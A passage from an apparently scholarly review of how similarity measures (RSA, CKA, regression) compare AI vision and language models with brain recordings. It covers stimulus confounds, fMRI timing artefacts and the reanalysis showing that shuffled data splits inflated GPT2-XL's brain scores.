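*Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) follows this procedure with Spearman's correlation, which compares only the rank order of the dissimilarities. The pairs are not independent. With 100 stimuli, each appears in 99 pairs, so an odd response to one stimulus can shift all of its pairs. Confidence intervals should therefore come from resampling the stimuli, as they do in that study.

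Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses similarities instead of dissimilarities. Let X and Y be the two tables of responses, with one row per stimulus and each column's mean subtracted. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖), where K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ

Each entry of K is the dot product of two response patterns. ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of K's squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) notes that RSA and CKA are equivalent under appropriate conditions. For example, they are equivalent if the researcher builds the RDMs from squared Euclidean distances, subtracts the row and column means from each RDM, and compares the results by their cosine.

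The measure determines which differences between two systems can lower their similarity score. The table shows how six changes to a network layer affect its score against a fixed brain region.

| Change to the layer | RSA, Euclidean distance | RSA, correlation distance | Linear CKA | Regression without a penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Put the units in a different order | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
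| Rotate all the patterns together | No effect | Usually an effect | No effect | No effect |
| Multiply all activations by one positive number | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Add a constant to one unit for every stimulus | No effect | Usually an effect | No effect | No effect |
| Double every unit's response to one stimulus | Usually an effect | No effect | Usually an effect | Usually an effect |
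| Stretch one unit's responses tenfold | Usually an effect | Usually an effect | Usually an effect | No effect |

Subtracting each voxel's mean response, a common preprocessing step, leaves a Euclidean RDM unchanged but can reorder the entries of a correlation-based RDM. The last row of the table shows why regression and RSA gave conflicting results for the layer described earlier, which has one unit for animacy and a much larger one for size. That layer's linear CKA score is also low, at 0.01.

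A hundred copies of a size unit with values of ±1 would have the same effect on distances as one with values of ±10. RSA and CKA therefore depend on how much of a layer's activity each property accounts for. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) makes the general point that two networks with the same kinds of response in different numbers can have arbitrarily different RDMs.

### What a shared RDM establishes

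Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2016), in *Inferring brain-computational mechanisms with models of activity measurements*, argue that RSA has a practical advantage over encoding models because it requires neither a large training set nor strong assumptions about the weights. Fitting an encoding model requires both because a single layer can have hundreds of thousands of units. The assumptions also become part of the hypothesis under test and can change which model performs best.

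They also give a theoretical reason for taking RDMs seriously. If the noise is equally strong in every direction of the response space and the RDMs use Euclidean distance, two representations with the same RDM carry the same information about the stimuli. Any readout that works on one will also work on the other, as long as it can adjust for a rotation. Linear readouts and many nonlinear ones can do this.

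Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, add that very different neurons can produce the same geometry. For example, if two neurons' responses to a rotating stimulus follow sine waves 90 degrees out of phase, their joint response traces a circle as the stimulus turns. Shifting both neurons' preferred angles by 20 degrees changes what each neuron responds to, but the circle and every distance on it stay the same. A neuron-by-neuron comparison would find a difference, even though any downstream area could compensate for it by changing its own weights.

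The argument concerns information that a readout could extract, which the system itself need not use. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* objects on these grounds that such measures cannot tell whether two systems share circuits or only produce indistinguishable aggregate outputs. The argument also requires equal RDMs, whereas published scores usually fall well short of 1. Its most serious limit is that it covers only the stimuli in the RDM.

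### A match that comes from the stimuli

Suppose one system codes whether a thing is alive and another codes whether it has a furry texture. A researcher tests both with a dog, a cat, a car and a lorry. In the first system, the dog and the cat are at distance 0 from each other, as are the car and the lorry, and every animal is at distance 1 from every vehicle. The second system gives the same six distances, because the animals are furry and the vehicles are not, so the two RDMs correlate at 1.

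The researcher now adds a furry toy car. The animacy system groups it with the vehicles, and the texture system groups it with the animals. Of the ten pairs, four have distance 1 in both systems, two have distance 0 in both, and four differ between the systems. The correlation falls to about 0.17. Neither system has changed, so the perfect match must have come from the choice of stimuli. Adding a hundred more photographs of ordinary dogs, cats, cars and lorries instead would have left the correlation at 1. CKA falls only to 0.44, so the same number means different things on the two measures.

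Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen's argument holds for the original four stimuli, where anyone who can read animacy from the first system can also read it from the second. This equivalence fails when the toy car is included, but a researcher who never tests one can't know that.

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2023), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, produced the same effect in real networks. They trained one copy of VGG-16, an image classifier, on ordinary photographs of ten kinds of object. They trained other copies on the same photographs with one pixel added to each, in a position that revealed the category. These copies classified perfectly with the pixel and near chance without it, so they had learned almost nothing about the objects.

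In one version, the researchers arranged the pixel positions to mirror the ordinary network's dissimilarities, so categories with similar representations in that network had pixels close together. On photographs with the pixels, the RSA score between the two networks approached the score between two ordinarily trained networks. The score was much lower when the pixel positions were unrelated to the ordinary network's geometry or reversed it.

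They then used recordings from macaque IT in place of the ordinary network, and a small patch in place of the pixel. A network that relied entirely on the patch matched the monkeys' IT as well as one trained on natural photographs did. In the last simulation, which used human IT, the researchers placed the pixels according to the category hierarchy alone instead of copying the brain's geometry. For example, they put the pixels for animate things near one another and those for faces near other faces. The score again equalled that of ordinary networks, and placing the pixels at random lowered it.

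The human IT simulation is the most worrying. In the other simulations, the researchers built the target's geometry into the stimuli, so a high score shows only that such a match can happen. But many unrelated features would follow the category hierarchy. Dogs, for example, resemble cats more than they resemble aeroplanes in shape, colour and texture. Dujmović and colleagues conclude that false inferences from RSA are probable, although they concede that their simulations cannot show whether such confounds produced any published score.

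One result from the macaque simulation favours RSA more than the paper's discussion suggests. The monkeys had seen the photographs without patches, and when the patch-reading networks received the same images, their scores with IT were low. RSA therefore separated these networks from ordinary ones once the monkeys and the networks saw identical images. Using identical images would not help with a confound already in the photographs, since both systems would receive it.

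Dujmović and colleagues discuss a philosophical reply to their argument from holism, the view that a representation gets its meaning from its relations to other representations in the same system. On this view, two systems with the same geometry represent the world alike by definition, whatever features they extract. Dujmović and colleagues answer that the geometry changes with the stimuli, and that holism leaves out what psychologists often want to know, such as whether people recognise objects by shape or by surface reflectance. A holist could accept both points and still say that the systems represent the tested stimuli alike. This claim is about matching similarity structure and does not support the further claim that the systems perform the same computation.

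*Contravariance Theory* offers a different defence, arguing that networks with minimal solutions to a sufficiently hard task share a core geometry. Reading one pixel is an easy task, so the argument would not cover the pixel networks. But the theory also implies that activity irrelevant to the task can obscure the shared core in a raw RSA comparison, which makes it a poor defence of the usual score. Grujičić (2024), in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, is more sceptical, concluding that evidence from RSA underdetermines whether these networks explain how the brain recognises objects.

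### Similarity that the recording adds or hides

An RDM measured from voxels may misrepresent the RDM of the neurons, which would distort any comparison with a network. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen give a worst case from V1, where neurons that prefer different orientations sit close together. Their stimuli are discs with a horizontal or vertical bar in the left half, the right half or both. If two discs have bars in both halves, but the orientation in each half differs between the discs, they drive entirely separate neurons and are as different as two stimuli can be in the neurons' RDM. Each voxel averages over neurons that prefer different orientations, so the two discs produce nearly the same voxel pattern. For this set of stimuli, Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen expect the voxels' RDM to correlate negatively with the neurons' RDM.

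Their remedy is to simulate how a scanner would measure the network. They average neighbouring units into artificial voxels, compute the RDM from those, and compare it with the brain's. To test the idea, they treated each of AlexNet's five convolutional layers as a possible brain and generated noisy voxel data from it. The method identified the correct layer every time, without being given the exact voxel size or position. In a real brain the averaging is less well understood, and the true model may not be among the candidates.

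Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019), in *Representational structure or task structure?*, found that the statistical analysis of fMRI data can produce similarities even from random noise. They re-examined an experiment in which people judged faces and houses under 16 task conditions, some of which tended to follow others. RSA on the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, sorted the conditions into groups that matched the structure of the task. Cai and colleagues then ran the same analysis on random noise, and the resulting similarities accounted for 84 ± 12 per cent of the variance in those from the real data.

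The cause lies in how researchers estimate response patterns. Blood flow is slow, so responses to successive events overlap, and a regression has to divide the signal among them. If D is the table of expected responses over time, β the true patterns and ε the noise, the estimated patterns are

β̂ = β + (DᵀD)⁻¹Dᵀε

The added term mixes the same noise into the estimates for several conditions, in proportions that depend on the order and spacing of the events. Conditions can therefore look similar or different merely because of when they occurred. Estimating patterns from separate scanning runs reduces the problem. Cai and colleagues propose Bayesian RSA, which estimates the similarity structure directly from the raw time series. It greatly reduces the bias but does not quite eliminate it when the signal is very weak.

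Timing can raise a network's score only if the network's RDM also follows the order of presentation. This seldom happens when each volunteer sees single photographs in a new random order. It is very likely to happen when a language model is tested on a story, because neighbouring sentences are close in meaning as well as in time.

### Easy properties and large components

Even with perfect recordings, the properties that dominate an RDM may not be the ones that matter most to the computation. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small network on 32 binary inputs to output an easy feature (the value of a single input) and a hard one (whether the sum of four other inputs was odd or even). The network computed both perfectly on new data, and both played the same part in its output. Yet the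 easy feature accounted for far more of the variance in the layer just before the output. A plot of the two largest principal components showed two clusters, divided entirely by the easy feature. Teaching the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it.

In an invented example, one layer codes an easy feature at ±3 and a hard feature at ±1, while another layer codes only the easy feature. Over the four combinations of the two features, RSA with Euclidean distances and linear CKA both still give the layers a similarity above 0.99. Such a score is therefore nearly useless to a researcher who wants to attribute the hard feature to a brain region.

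CKA is especially prone to this because it squares the variance of each component, so the easy feature, which has nine times the variance of the hard one, gets 81 times the weight. Angular Procrustes, another measure, rotates one set of patterns to fit the other as closely as possible and scores the angle that remains. It gives about 0.80 for the same two layers, on a scale where a right angle scores 0.

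In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) tested how high a similarity score can get without the information in neural recordings being reproduced. They started with random numbers and adjusted them step by step to raise their similarity to recordings from monkeys, checking at intervals whether a decoder could read the task's variables from the adjusted numbers. In one dataset, monkeys had to attend to either the colour or the motion of a display. CKA came close to 1 even though a decoder could distinguish these two conditions less well from the adjusted numbers than from the real neurons. Optimising CKA reproduced the largest component of the recordings early and smaller ones only at very high scores, while optimising angular Procrustes reproduced the smaller components sooner.

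They also looked for the score at which the artificial data carried most of the task information. For angular Procrustes, this score was about 0.5 in one dataset and 0.8 in another. Within a single dataset, it ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1 across six measures, and which networks scored as most brain-like also depended on the measure. A general rule such as "above 0.7 is good" therefore can't be justified.

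Nobody trains ordinary networks to raise CKA, so these experiments show that a high score can mislead but give little evidence of how often it does. They apply more directly to networks trained to match brain data, because that training can raise the score through the same shortcut.

### Equivalent codes with different RDMs

Similarity measures can also make two systems look different when they do the same job. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) gives an example with four neurons that code a direction on a circle, with preferred directions 90 degrees apart. Each neuron responds most to its preferred direction, less to directions on either side, and not at all to the opposite half of the circle. Rotating all four preferred directions by the same angle φ does not change how well a linear readout can recover the coded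 direction.

Changing φ does change the similarities. For four test stimuli at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, the dot product between the patterns of neighbouring stimuli is sin φ cos φ. When φ is 0, each stimulus drives one neuron and no two stimuli share a neuron. When φ is 45 degrees, each stimulus drives two neurons and shares one with each neighbour, which gives neighbours a similarity of one half. Linear CKA between the two versions is 0.82 instead of 1. RSA cannot give a score, because at φ = 0 all six dissimilarities are equal and there is no variation to correlate.

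In Kriegeskorte and Wei's example of the circle, shifting the preferred angles left every distance unchanged. Here, it changes them because each neuron does not respond for half of the circle, as is true of many real neurons, so the shift no longer rotates the response patterns. The two versions also differ in what a linear readout can separate. It can separate the stimuli at 0 and 180 degrees from those at 90 and 270 when φ = 0, but not when φ = 45 degrees, because the patterns of each pair then add up to the same total. Whether the difference in similarity is misleading therefore depends on which capacity the analogy concerns.

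The problem shrinks as the number of neurons grows. The neighbours' similarity, scaled so that each stimulus has a similarity of 1 with itself, varies by up to 0.5 with four neurons and by about 0.10 with eight. The problem persists in larger populations when the neurons are narrowly tuned. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also found that training, or a penalty on activity, can leave a large network with only four effective neurons. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) finds that, in simpler networks without such nonlinearities, RSA reliably tracks function only when constraints force a unique similarity matrix.

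### Choosing stimuli that separate the hypotheses

As the toy car example suggests, researchers can write down the RDM that each hypothesis predicts before recording anything, then choose stimuli for which the predictions disagree. Adding a hairless cat to the five earlier stimuli lowers the correlation between the animacy and texture RDMs to about −0.11, so a brain region can hardly match both. Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic*, likewise call for more studies that manipulate images for theoretical reasons. However, this approach can't protect against alternative hypotheses that nobody has thought of.

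Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025), in *When word order matters*, applied this principle to sentences. Most sentences that differ in meaning also differ in their words, so a model that ignores word order can still get a good score. The researchers wrote 108 sentences in six blocks, each using a similar set of words. One block began with "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director". Some variants added or removed details but kept the main event, while others kept the words but swapped the participants, which changed who did what. Thirty people read every sentence four times in a 7-tesla MRI scanner.

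The researchers compared four kinds of model. The simplest averaged fixed word vectors, so it ignored word order. The second was a set of five transformer language models, whose scores they averaged. The third, VerbNet-CN, kept a separate vector for each semantic role, such as the one who acts or the thing acted upon. The fourth, AMR-Smatch, represented each sentence as a graph of its meaning.

Over all 5,778 sentence pairs, every model correlated positively with the language network, and the transformers did no better than the word average. The results differed for the 918 pairs within blocks. The table also shows how well each model matched the similarity ratings of 502 other people for those pairs.

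| Model | Correlation with language network | Correlation with human ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word average | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| AMR-Smatch | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| VerbNet-CN | 0.070 | 0.698 |

The word average correlates negatively with the brain data because the study used sentences whose word overlap conflicts with their similarity in meaning. Under the word average, swapped sentences are nearly identical and sentences with added details are less alike, while the brain data tended to show the reverse. Fodor and colleagues conclude that the brain's sentence representations are sensitive to semantic roles in a way transformer representations are not, at least for these sentences.

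The reviewers' reports published with *When word order matters* qualify this conclusion. One reviewer pointed out that a transformer was the best model when the comparison included every pair, and that transformers matched human ratings as well as or better than the other models did. The researchers replied that they had preregistered the within-block comparison as their main interest, and reported that the transformers' advantage across all pairs disappeared once they controlled for similarities in the visual cortex.

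The reviewer noted that the structural models' correlations were strongest in the visual cortex, which is not expected to represent semantic roles, and that they weakened elsewhere after the researchers removed the visual cortex's influence. Fodor and colleagues found that the four models kept the same ranking under this control. Visual form can still explain part of the correlations, which were already small. VerbNet-CN's correlation of 0.070, for example, corresponds to about half a per cent of the variance in the ranks.

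Two ways of comparing the same meaning graphs gave brain correlations of opposite sign, and the researchers accept that each result applies to a model together with its similarity measure. Another reviewer objected that many sentence pairs differed in more than one respect, so the design did not isolate a single structural change. The human ratings had almost no correlation with the brain data. Fodor and colleagues suggest that this is because rating pairs side by side is too different from reading one sentence at a time. If so, the brain RDM may reflect things other than the meaning that people can report, and a model could represent that meaning correctly but still fail to match the RDM.

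A further objection was that RSA does not test whether a model encodes syntax. The researchers agree, and their data support the point. When they asked GPT-4 to rate the within-block pairs directly, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.838, higher than any model in the table. GPT-4 could therefore use word order, even if order accounts for little of the variance in a transformer's sentence representation, much like the hard feature in Lampinen and colleagues' network. One way to look for word-order information would be to fit an encoding model to five of the blocks and test it on the sixth, since regression can give extra weight to a small component that barely affects RSA.

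## Ruling out timing, sentence length and word content

A language model's brain score can come from when each sentence appeared, how long it was or which words it contained. The fullest dispute over these possibilities concerns *The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021), an influential study that scored 43 language models against three sets of brain recordings. It concluded that the brain's language system is optimised for predictive processing. A group at the University of California, Los Angeles, later reanalysed the same recordings and found that much simpler features account for most of what the best model predicted.

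### The claim and its evidence

The three datasets differ in almost every respect. The ceilings in the table are correlations, as Schrimpf and colleagues estimated them.

| Dataset | Participants and task | Recording | Size | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passages (Pereira2018) | Ten people read short passages, one sentence at a time | fMRI | 627 sentences in two experiments | 0.32 |
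| Sentences (Fedorenko2016) | Five people read 52 sentences, one word at a time | Electrodes on the brain | 416 words, 97 electrodes | 0.17 |
| Stories (Blank2014) | Five people listened to eight stories | fMRI | 1,317 scans, two seconds apart | 0.20 |

The simplest models, such as GloVe, gave each word one fixed vector regardless of context, and the most complex were transformers. Unidirectional transformers use only earlier words and learn by predicting the next one, while bidirectional transformers learn by filling in missing words from the context on both sides.

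The best model overall was GPT2-XL, a unidirectional transformer with about 1.5 billion weights. It reached nearly 100 per cent of the ceiling on the passages and sentences, and 32 per cent on the stories. Because the ceilings are low, a full score on the passages is a correlation of about 0.32, which accounts for a tenth of the total variance. On the stories, the raw correlation was about 0.06.

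Schrimpf and colleagues relied more on trends across models than on any single score. Models that were better at predicting the next word also had higher brain scores, with an average correlation of 0.44. The researchers found no such relationship for the other language tasks they tried. Models that scored well on the passages also tended to score well on the sentences and the stories, and the researchers took this to rule out a quirk of one dataset as the explanation. Even untrained models scored well above chance, which suggested that the transformer architecture contributes to the match.

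Such a trend is stronger evidence than a single high score, as in the 2014 work on object recognition. But consistent results across datasets can't rule out a fault in the method that produced all the scores.

### Neighbouring sentences in the training and test sets

The reanalysis first appeared as a preprint, *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024), and then in much expanded form as *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026). Both begin with how the original study divided its data. Schrimpf and colleagues used shuffled splits, which assign individual sentences to the training or test set at random. A contiguous split puts each whole passage in one set or the other.

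The difference matters because brain responses a few seconds apart resemble each other for reasons that may be unrelated to the stimuli. The blood response is slow, and a reader's alertness can stay high or low for a whole passage. Suppose a voxel's response is low throughout a passage about beekeeping. If the first and third sentences are in the training set, the regression can learn to predict a low response to similar sentences. Any model that gives similar activations to sentences from the same passage will then correctly predict the response to the second sentence. If a fifth of the sentences are held out at random, a test sentence from a four-sentence passage has a more than 99 per cent chance of having at least one other sentence from that passage in the training set.

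To find out how much this effect could explain by itself, the researchers built a model with no linguistic content, called the orthogonal autocorrelated sequences model. Autocorrelation is the similarity of a signal to itself a short time later. The model has one unit for every sentence in the dataset. Each sentence activates its own unit most strongly, and activates the units of other sentences in the same passage less strongly the further away they are. It doesn't activate the units of other passages. For example, the second sentence of a four-sentence passage might activate that passage's units at 0.6, 1, 0.6 and 0.1. As a matrix, the model is an identity matrix with a Gaussian blur inside each passage.

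Under a shuffled split, the regression fits weights for the units that the first and third sentences activate. The second sentence also activates those units, so it gets a similar prediction. Under a contiguous split, none of a test passage's units was active during training, so their weights stay at zero and the model scores zero by construction.

With shuffled splits, this model did about as well as GPT2-XL or better on all three datasets. When Hadidi and colleagues repeated the comparison with and without a ridge penalty, and with three ways of combining activations over the words of a sentence, GPT2-XL never did significantly better.

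Two models can have equal scores but predict different parts of the response, so the researchers also measured the overlap. They fitted a regression with both sets of features and calculated

share accounted for = 1 − (R²_both − R²_simple) / R²_network

where each R² is the share of variance explained in held-out data. If the network explains 10 per cent, the simple model 8 per cent and the two together 11 per cent, the network adds 3 points to the simple model. The simple model then accounts for 70 per cent of what the network explains.

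By this measure, Feghhi and colleagues found that the autocorrelation model accounted for 81.5 per cent of the variance GPT2-XL explained in the first passage experiment and 62.7 per cent in the second. The 2026 paper combines the two experiments and reports a figure of over 80 per cent. The figure was lower for the sentences, at over 50 per cent, perhaps because electrode recordings are less autocorrelated than fMRI. For the stories, it was nearly 100 per cent.

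Sentences in the same passage share a topic and are presented close together in time, so the autocorrelation model also captures some of the response to the topic. These figures therefore do not mean that four-fifths of GPT2-XL's score was an artefact. The researchers acknowledge this, but argue that a shuffled split cannot separate the response to topic from the effect of timing, so it cannot support a claim about language.

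Shuffling also changed which layers looked best. On the passages, GPT2-XL's early and late layers scored highest with shuffled splits, while the middle layers scored highest with contiguous ones. Across the 48 layers, the two sets of scores correlated at between −0.60 and −0.86, depending on how the researchers combined the activations. Schrimpf and colleagues' published figure shows the middle layers ahead, but Feghhi and colleagues found the opposite pattern in the scores released with the code and could not explain the discrepancy. On the sentences, the two kinds of split agreed moderately well. Subtracting a fixed amount would not correct shuffled scores, because the distortion differs between layers and between datasets.

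### How random weights carry length and position

Although an untrained GPT2-XL has random weights and has learned nothing about language, Feghhi and colleagues identified two properties of the text that its activations still reflect.

The first confound is sentence length. Every transformer layer passes each token (a word or word fragment) through a small network containing a nonlinear function called GELU. In an untrained network, the inputs to this function average zero. GELU leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged but pushes negative ones towards zero, so its outputs have a positive average, about 0.28 if the inputs follow a standard normal distribution. The next set of random weights turns this average into a fixed pattern that is added to every token's activations. Summing the activations over a sentence adds up one copy of the pattern per token. A twenty-token sentence therefore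 contains twice as much of it as a ten-token sentence, and a linear regression can easily detect the difference.

The second is the sentence's position in its passage. GPT-2 encodes word order by adding a different vector to the token at each position. Before training, these vectors are random, but they are the same for every passage. The researchers gave the network each sentence together with the sentences before it, so second sentences always occupied roughly the same positions and received roughly the same vectors. Feeding in each sentence alone would remove this cue, since every sentence would start at the first position.

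Feghhi and colleagues tested this explanation with five numbers per sentence, four for its position in the passage and one for its length in words. GPT2-XL has 1,600 units in each layer, but the five numbers accounted for 98.4 per cent of what the untrained network explained in the first passage experiment and 100 per cent in the second. Adding the network to them did not significantly improve the prediction of any voxel after correction for multiple tests. Hadidi and colleagues obtained the same result on all three datasets, with position and word rate adapted to each.

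For these recordings, this removes the evidence that an untrained transformer computes anything brain-like. Untrained networks also score above chance in larger datasets, and each of those results needs its own test. The five numbers show why reducing the number of dimensions is not a sufficient control. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2026) reports that correlations between language models and fMRI survive such a reduction, so they are unlikely to come merely from having too many units. They could still come from a nuisance feature, which may need only one or two dimensions.

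### What the trained network adds

Trained GPT2-XL kept some predictive power when Feghhi and colleagues held out whole passages. They then added features to the regression one group at a time, from the simplest to the most complex. These included fixed word vectors, like GloVe's, and sense vectors, which distinguished, for example, a mouse that is an animal from one that is a computer device. To represent syntax, they averaged GPT2-XL's activations over 100 sentences with the same grammatical structure but different content words.

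| Features in the regression | Variance explained, first experiment | Variance explained, second experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT2-XL alone | 3.15% | 3.71% |
| Position and length | 1.34% | 3.14% |
| With word vectors | 2.48% | 3.95% |
| With word senses | 2.60% | 3.98% |
| With syntax | 2.68% | 4.25% |
| With GPT2-XL | 3.19% | 4.49% |

In the first experiment, position, sentence length and fixed word vectors reached about four-fifths of GPT2-XL's score for predicting brain activity. In the second, they predicted it better than GPT2-XL did. Adding GPT2-XL to all the other features raised the explained variance by about 19 per cent in the first experiment and 6 per cent in the second. The trained network's added contribution was therefore a small part of a score that was already low.

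The 2026 paper reached a similar result with position, word rate and GloVe, which accounted for more than 85 per cent of what GPT2-XL explained on the passages. Position and word rate alone accounted for more than 80 per cent of what it explained on the sentences and nearly all of what it explained on the stories. Adding GPT2-XL to these features significantly improved prediction for about 3.4 per cent of voxels and 4.7 per cent of electrodes. Three other language models, including a recurrent one, gave similar results.

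Anyone repeating this analysis should give each group of features its own ridge penalty, a method called banded ridge regression. A single penalty tends to underweight a group of five features beside the network's 1,600, so the analysis may attribute to the network information that the five already contain. The network's many features can also lead to overfitting, because the passage experiments provide only 384 and 243 sentences for fitting 1,600 weights to noisy data. Hadidi and colleagues concede that overfitting may have hidden part of the contribution of large models.

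Most of the earlier findings about which models performed better also failed to hold with contiguous splits. Unidirectional transformers no longer consistently beat bidirectional transformers or recurrent models. Part of their earlier advantage came from representing each sentence by its last token alone, which in the passage data was always a full stop. Every token in a bidirectional model can draw on the whole sentence, so there is no reason to expect the full stop to summarise it best. With the last token, 51.1 per cent of pairwise comparisons on the passages significantly favoured the unidirectional model. Averaging or summing over all tokens reduced this to less than 10 per cent.

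The link with next-word prediction depended on two models. Hadidi and colleagues correlated the new brain scores with the prediction scores that the original study had published for 36 of its models. The correlation was significant across all 36 but not across the 34 that use context. The other two use fixed word vectors and did badly on both measures. The agreement between datasets also mostly disappeared when the fixed-vector models were excluded. These results show that the original evidence was weak, but they don't rule out a relationship, because with so few participants the analysis could have missed a modest one.

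### When a control removes part of the function

The share of a network's score that a simple feature accounts for measures overlap, and it can be large even when the brain doesn't respond to that feature at all. A share of 81 per cent therefore doesn't mean that only 19 per cent of the score concerns language.

Suppose a brain area responds only to how much of a sentence's meaning the reader has built up so far, and a network represents that quantity perfectly. Meaning builds up as the sentence goes on, so suppose the quantity correlates with word position at 0.9. Position alone then explains 0.9² = 81 per cent of the variance that the network explains, and adding position to the network does not improve the prediction. The formula therefore gives 81 per cent, even though the area does not respond to position itself.

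Something like this may be true of the sentence dataset. The study that first reported those recordings found that activity at many electrodes rises from word to word, and attributed the rise to the brain building up the sentence's meaning. Hadidi and colleagues accept that they can't tell whether position predicts activity at these electrodes because the brain tracks position, because meaning builds up with it, or both. For the stories, the positional signal is a drift at the start of each recording, which looks much more like a nuisance signal.

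No regression on the same 52 sentences can separate the effect of word position from that of meaning, because every sentence has eight words and many have similar syntax, so meaning builds up as position increases. A researcher would need sentences in which meaning builds up at different rates, for example some that become clear at the third word and others that make no sense until the last. With existing data, she can report the network's score both with and without the control for position, since the network's true contribution probably lies between the two.

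### Word content and syntax

Even if position and length don't explain how well a network predicts brain responses, individual words might. Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) tested this on the passage data in *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*. They altered the sentences they gave to GPT2-XL and kept the brain recordings unchanged.

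Seven conditions changed the word order, from one swap of neighbouring words to a full scramble. Five deleted particular kinds of word, such as everything except nouns. Four replaced the sentence with another, ranging from a paraphrase to a sentence on an unrelated topic. A random word list of the same length served as a baseline. The regression was trained on intact sentences in some analyses and on altered ones in others, because a regression trained only on normal sentences might fail on scrambled ones merely because the activations are unfamiliar, even if word order contributes nothing.

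Content words contributed most to the brain score. Word order and function words such as "the" and "in" contributed much less, whichever way the researchers trained the regression. Alterations that lowered the brain score also tended to make the text harder for GPT2-XL to predict.

Kauf and colleagues used shuffled splits, however, which affects their conclusion because a shuffled split rewards any model that groups sentences by passage. Content words help identify the passage a sentence comes from. A scrambled sentence about beekeepers is still recognisably about beekeepers, but one reduced to its function words could come from any passage. Content words would therefore matter most even if the brain data contained only slow drift. Feghhi and colleagues raise this concern and note that it applies even when the network receives each sentence without its context.

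Kauf and colleagues shuffled so that the training set would cover more topics. Hadidi and colleagues show that keeping passages whole can also provide this coverage. The dataset has three or four passages on each topic, so the researcher can hold out one and train on the others.

The results under contiguous splits match the order of importance reported by Kauf and colleagues. Word vectors added much more to position and length than syntax did in the first experiment, though the gap was smaller in the second. But the passage data are poorly suited to separating these features, because position and word rate alone accounted for about 55 per cent of what GloVe explained and over 80 per cent of what the syntactic features explained. Syntax's small contribution to GPT2-XL's score on these passages therefore does not show that the language network is insensitive to syntax. Sentences designed to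 set word overlap against meaning, like those of Fodor and colleagues, are a better test of that.

### Activity before a word begins

Some evidence for prediction in the brain comes from the timing of brain activity relative to each word. Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, recorded from electrodes in people listening to a podcast. They fitted encoding models at different times around each word's onset and found that they could use a word's vector to predict brain activity recorded before the listener heard the word. They took this as a sign that the brain had anticipated the word.

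In 2025, Schönmann and colleagues replied in the journal *eLife* that correlations within the stimulus can produce such a result. Neighbouring words are related, so the vector of the next word contains information about the current one. Suppose one feature of each word correlates at 0.3 with the same feature of the word before. Suppose also that a brain area responds only to the word being heard, and its activity correlates at 0.2 with that word's feature. The next word's feature will then correlate with activity before its onset at 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, even though the brain has made no prediction. Over 5,000 independent words, that is more than four standard errors above zero.

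If listeners predict upcoming words, brain activity before a word's onset should be easier to predict when they can guess the word. Correlation within the stimulus can also explain this effect, because guessable words are more closely related to the words before them. GPT-2 activations add to this correlation because the network computes them partly from the preceding words.

Contiguous splits do not help with this problem, because neighbouring words are related in the test passages too. Removing everything that earlier words can explain is too severe, because any prediction the brain makes must come from that context and would be removed along with the artefact.

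A better check is to repeat the analysis on something that cannot anticipate words, such as the audio recording. "Thank" often comes just before "you", so the vector for "you" will predict the sound before "you" begins. If the audio shows the same pattern before onset as the brain does, the pattern is not evidence that the brain anticipates words.

### How far the criticism reaches

In *Open review of Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues* (2025), the neuroscientist Samuel Nastase responds in detail to the 2025 preprint of Hadidi and colleagues' *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*. He agrees that shuffled splits undermine central results of the 2021 study, but worries that readers will apply this criticism to the whole field.

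His first reason is that many researchers had avoided the mistake. He lists more than a dozen studies that used contiguous splits or separate test stories, including the work of Goldstein and colleagues and *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain* (Caucheteux, Gramfort and King, 2023), which analysed data from 304 people listening to stories. Many fMRI studies since 2016 have also controlled for word rate. The published paper supports this. Hadidi and colleagues identified eight studies with shuffled splits, including *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language* (Hosseini and colleagues, 2024), which reused the original procedure for the passage data. They also reviewed 28 studies of other datasets and found shuffled splits in only one.

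Nastase also objects that the three datasets are small and unusual. Isolated sentences and short expository passages may not engage readers much, and pauses between sentences impose a rhythm on the recordings. The choice of voxels could also matter, because a voxel can pass the language localiser while responding almost equally to every sentence, which leaves little variation for a language model to predict. Hadidi and colleagues list this as a limitation and agree that position and word rate may predict responses unusually well inside the language network.

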